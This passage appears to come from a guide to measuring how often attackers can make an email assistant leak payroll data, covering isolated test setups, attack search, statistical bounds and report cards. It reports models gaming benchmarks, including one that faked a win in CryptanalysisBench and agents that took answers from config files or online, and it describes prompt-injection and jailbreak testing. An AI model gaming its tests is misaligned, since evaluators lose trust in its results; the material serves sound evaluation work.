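Models have found ways to pass real tests without solving the task. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) has language models try to break real encryption schemes, hash functions and signatures by playing the security games that cryptographers use. In an early version, a GPT model took over the program that ran the games and set up a fake one that reported a win, which the benchmark accepted. CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests in 2025 and found that some agents had discovered the answer to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file, while others had looked up published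 solutions online.

*CryptanalysisBench* now runs the attacking model and the challenger in separate containers (isolated software environments). The challenger's container holds all the keys, and the model can reach it only through a web interface that answers the queries the game allows. The model must submit a finished attack program, which the benchmark runs again with fresh secrets. If the game involves guessing a coin flip, the program must win at least 17 of 20 new games, which blind guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the time.

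The email test needs the same separation:

- The attack program can send email, edit the shared files if its profile allows it, and receive the transcripts it is entitled to.
- The assistant runs in its own container with a simulated mail server.
- The scorer draws new payroll figures for each game and reads the outgoing mail. The attack program has no connection to it.

The evaluator should log every attempt, including practice runs, with the text sent, the assistant's tool calls, the software versions and the scorer's decision. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because existing logs weren't detailed enough to recalculate the published rates. If an email never arrives or the software crashes, the evaluator should record a failed run, since the assistant hasn't resisted anything.

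Someone should also read the log of every win. Fluri and colleagues found that models broke 14 full-strength schemes with no known fast attack, but ten of these breaks exploited bugs in the sample code and only two exploited flaws in the design. An attack on the email assistant might similarly succeed because of a bug in the simulated mail server.

### Searching for attacks

The evaluator prepares forty scenarios, each with an inbox and a user's request. The attack programs can practise on ten, and the evaluator reserves the other thirty for the measured games. CAISI split AgentDojo's office tasks in a similar way. The assistant's developers shouldn't see those thirty either, or they could adjust the defence to fit them.

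A good search starts with attacks that have worked elsewhere. In the competition with 13 models, CAISI and its partners found families of "universal" attacks that often worked across models and scenarios. Using several attack programs also helps. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct winning inputs with three attacking models as with the best one alone, although the three played three times as many battles in total.

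The search should include plain repetition as a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified harmful request to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that made its answers more random. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different judges, but it suggests that much of the method's success could come from the number of tries.

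After the search, the evaluator freezes the best attack program for each profile and runs it ten times in each of the thirty scenarios. The program can still revise its emails during a game if the profile gives it transcripts. Suppose these are the results:

| Profile | Wins by its own program | Reported wins |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor with fifteen tries and transcripts | 18 of 300 | 24 of 300 |
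| Persistent outsider | 24 of 300 | 24 of 300 |
| Former contractor with one try | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Mass mailer | Not tested | Covered by the former contractor |

The strongest attacker's program won 18 games, so the evaluator tested the two profiles below it. The outsider's program won 24, probably because the contractor's program wasted some of its tries on the shared drive. The stronger contractor could also run the outsider's program, so the evaluator reports, for each profile, the highest rate of any program that the profile's powers allow. With this rule, reported rates never fall as the attacker gains powers. The highest of several measured rates tends to slightly overstate the program's true rate, so a careful evaluator would run that program again on new scenarios.

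The mass mailer needs no test of its own because the former contractor is stronger and never won. This shortcut depends on the quality of the contractor's program, which should have tried the best single email during the search. The three tests take 900 games and at most 9,300 live attempts, plus the benign controls.

### What 300 games can show

By the 3/n rule, the former contractor's 300 games without a win give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the win rate, if the games are independent. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of no wins in 300 games would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

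The usual formula for error bars doesn't work when there are no wins. It estimates the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary between repeated tests, as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of games. With no wins, p is zero and so is the error bar, which would imply that the evaluator is certain of the rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that this formula also makes intervals too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

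They recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate instead of the measured one. The outsider won 24 of 300 games, or 8%, which gives a Wilson interval of 5.4% to 11.6%.

But that interval assumes 300 independent games, and the evaluator ran only thirty scenarios. Suppose all 24 wins came from six scenarios, with four wins in each. The attacker's success clearly depends on the scenario, so ten games in one inbox provide less information than ten games in different inboxes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which treat the games in each scenario as a group. At 8%, the average is 0.8 wins per scenario. The calculation adds up the squared differences from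 that average:

6 × (4 − 0.8)² + 24 × (0 − 0.8)² = 76.8

The square root of 76.8, divided by 300 games, gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 from the formula for independent games. The 300 games therefore give about as much information as 86 independent ones, and a Wilson interval based on 86 games is 3.9% to 15.7%. This interval is approximate, because Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are also unreliable in small samples. The correction can be larger in practice. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

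Miller's correction doesn't help with the former contractor, because with no wins it also gives zero. The evaluator can instead calculate the worst case, in which the scenario completely determines the outcome. There would then be only thirty independent results, and the upper bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. The true bound is between 1% and 9.5%, and the report should give both numbers.

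New scenarios therefore usually add more precision than repeats. In an example by Miller, questions range evenly in difficulty from those a model always gets wrong to those it always gets right. Repeating thirty such questions any number of times gives no more precision than asking ninety once each.

Games that share an attack aren't independent either. If the evaluator puts the same email in 300 different inboxes and it never works, the result is good evidence about that email, but it covers only one example of what an attacker might write.

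The bound also applies only to the former contractor's budget of one attempt per game. Over 100 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success. To make a claim about 100 attempts, an evaluator has to run games with 100 attempts.

### The report

The main result should fit on one line:

> In the payroll leak test of Email assistant 4.2, the persistent outsider (15 emails with transcripts) won 24 of 300 games, or 8% (95% interval 4–16%, 30 scenarios). The count for benign controls was 3 of 300. The assistant completed 94% of ordinary requests.

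Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which is why the line includes the thirty scenarios. A short report card gives the rest:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Email assistant 4.2, with model version, system prompt, tools and filters attached; tested December 2026 |
| Violation | A payroll figure sent to an address the user hadn't named; misses figures written out in words |
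| Strongest relevant profile | Contractor with fifteen tries and transcripts: 24 of 300 games, 8% (4–16%), using the outsider's program |
| Other profiles | Persistent outsider: 24 of 300. Former contractor with one try: 0 of 300, upper bound 1% if games are independent and 9.5% in the worst case. Mass mailer: covered by the former contractor |
| Benign controls | 3 of 300 for the fifteen-try games, so the attacker's advantage is 7 percentage points |
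| Useful work | 94% of requests completed without an attack, 88% under attack |
| Search | Three attack programs, 1,000 practice runs each, ten practice scenarios |
| Not tested | Payroll figures in words, false summaries, attackers who can edit the assistant's memory |

Each violation needs its own card, or at least its own row, because attack success rates can differ widely between violations. One of the applications Zhou and colleagues tested was Inbox Zero, a real email assistant. Across four red-teaming services, attackers got it to send phishing emails in 12 of 12 runs and to leak secrets from old emails in 11 of 12, but to leak private values from its knowledge base in only 1 of 12.

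If the company later tests version 4.3, the evaluator should use the same scenarios and compare the versions scenario by scenario. An inbox that is hard to attack in one version is likely to be hard in the other, and the comparison removes that shared variation. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

### How the result can mislead

If a test finds no successful attack, the search may just have been weak. *CryptanalysisBench* can measure the strength of the search because 49 of its schemes have known practical attacks, so any failure to break them is a failure of the search. The strongest model broke 42 of them in two hours and 47 in sixteen. In many of the benchmark's other tasks that it solved only with the extra time, it had found the weakness in the shorter run but hadn't finished the attack. An evaluator can do a similar check by running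 the attack program on a copy of the email assistant with its defences switched off. If the program can't succeed there, its failure against the real assistant is poor evidence of safety.

Leaked scoring can make the assistant look less safe or safer than it is. An attack program with access to the scorer wins too often, while a developer who knows the predicate can build a filter that blocks only exact figures. Keeping the measured scenarios secret doesn't prevent such a filter, because the company helped write the predicate. The evaluator can keep a second check in reserve, such as having people read a sample of the assistant's outgoing mail for salaries written in words.

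The company can also choose an attacker profile that makes the assistant look safer. If it reports only the former contractor's test, it can truthfully advertise that attackers won none of 300 games, even though a persistent outsider won 24. It can do the same with the choice of goal, as the Inbox Zero results show. The buyer or the evaluator should therefore choose the profiles and violations, and the card should list relevant ones that nobody tested.

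Readers may also mistake an upper bound for a guarantee. A true rate just under 1% would still mean about ten leaked payroll sheets from attacks on 1,000 inboxes. A better attack program could also succeed far more often than the one the evaluator froze.
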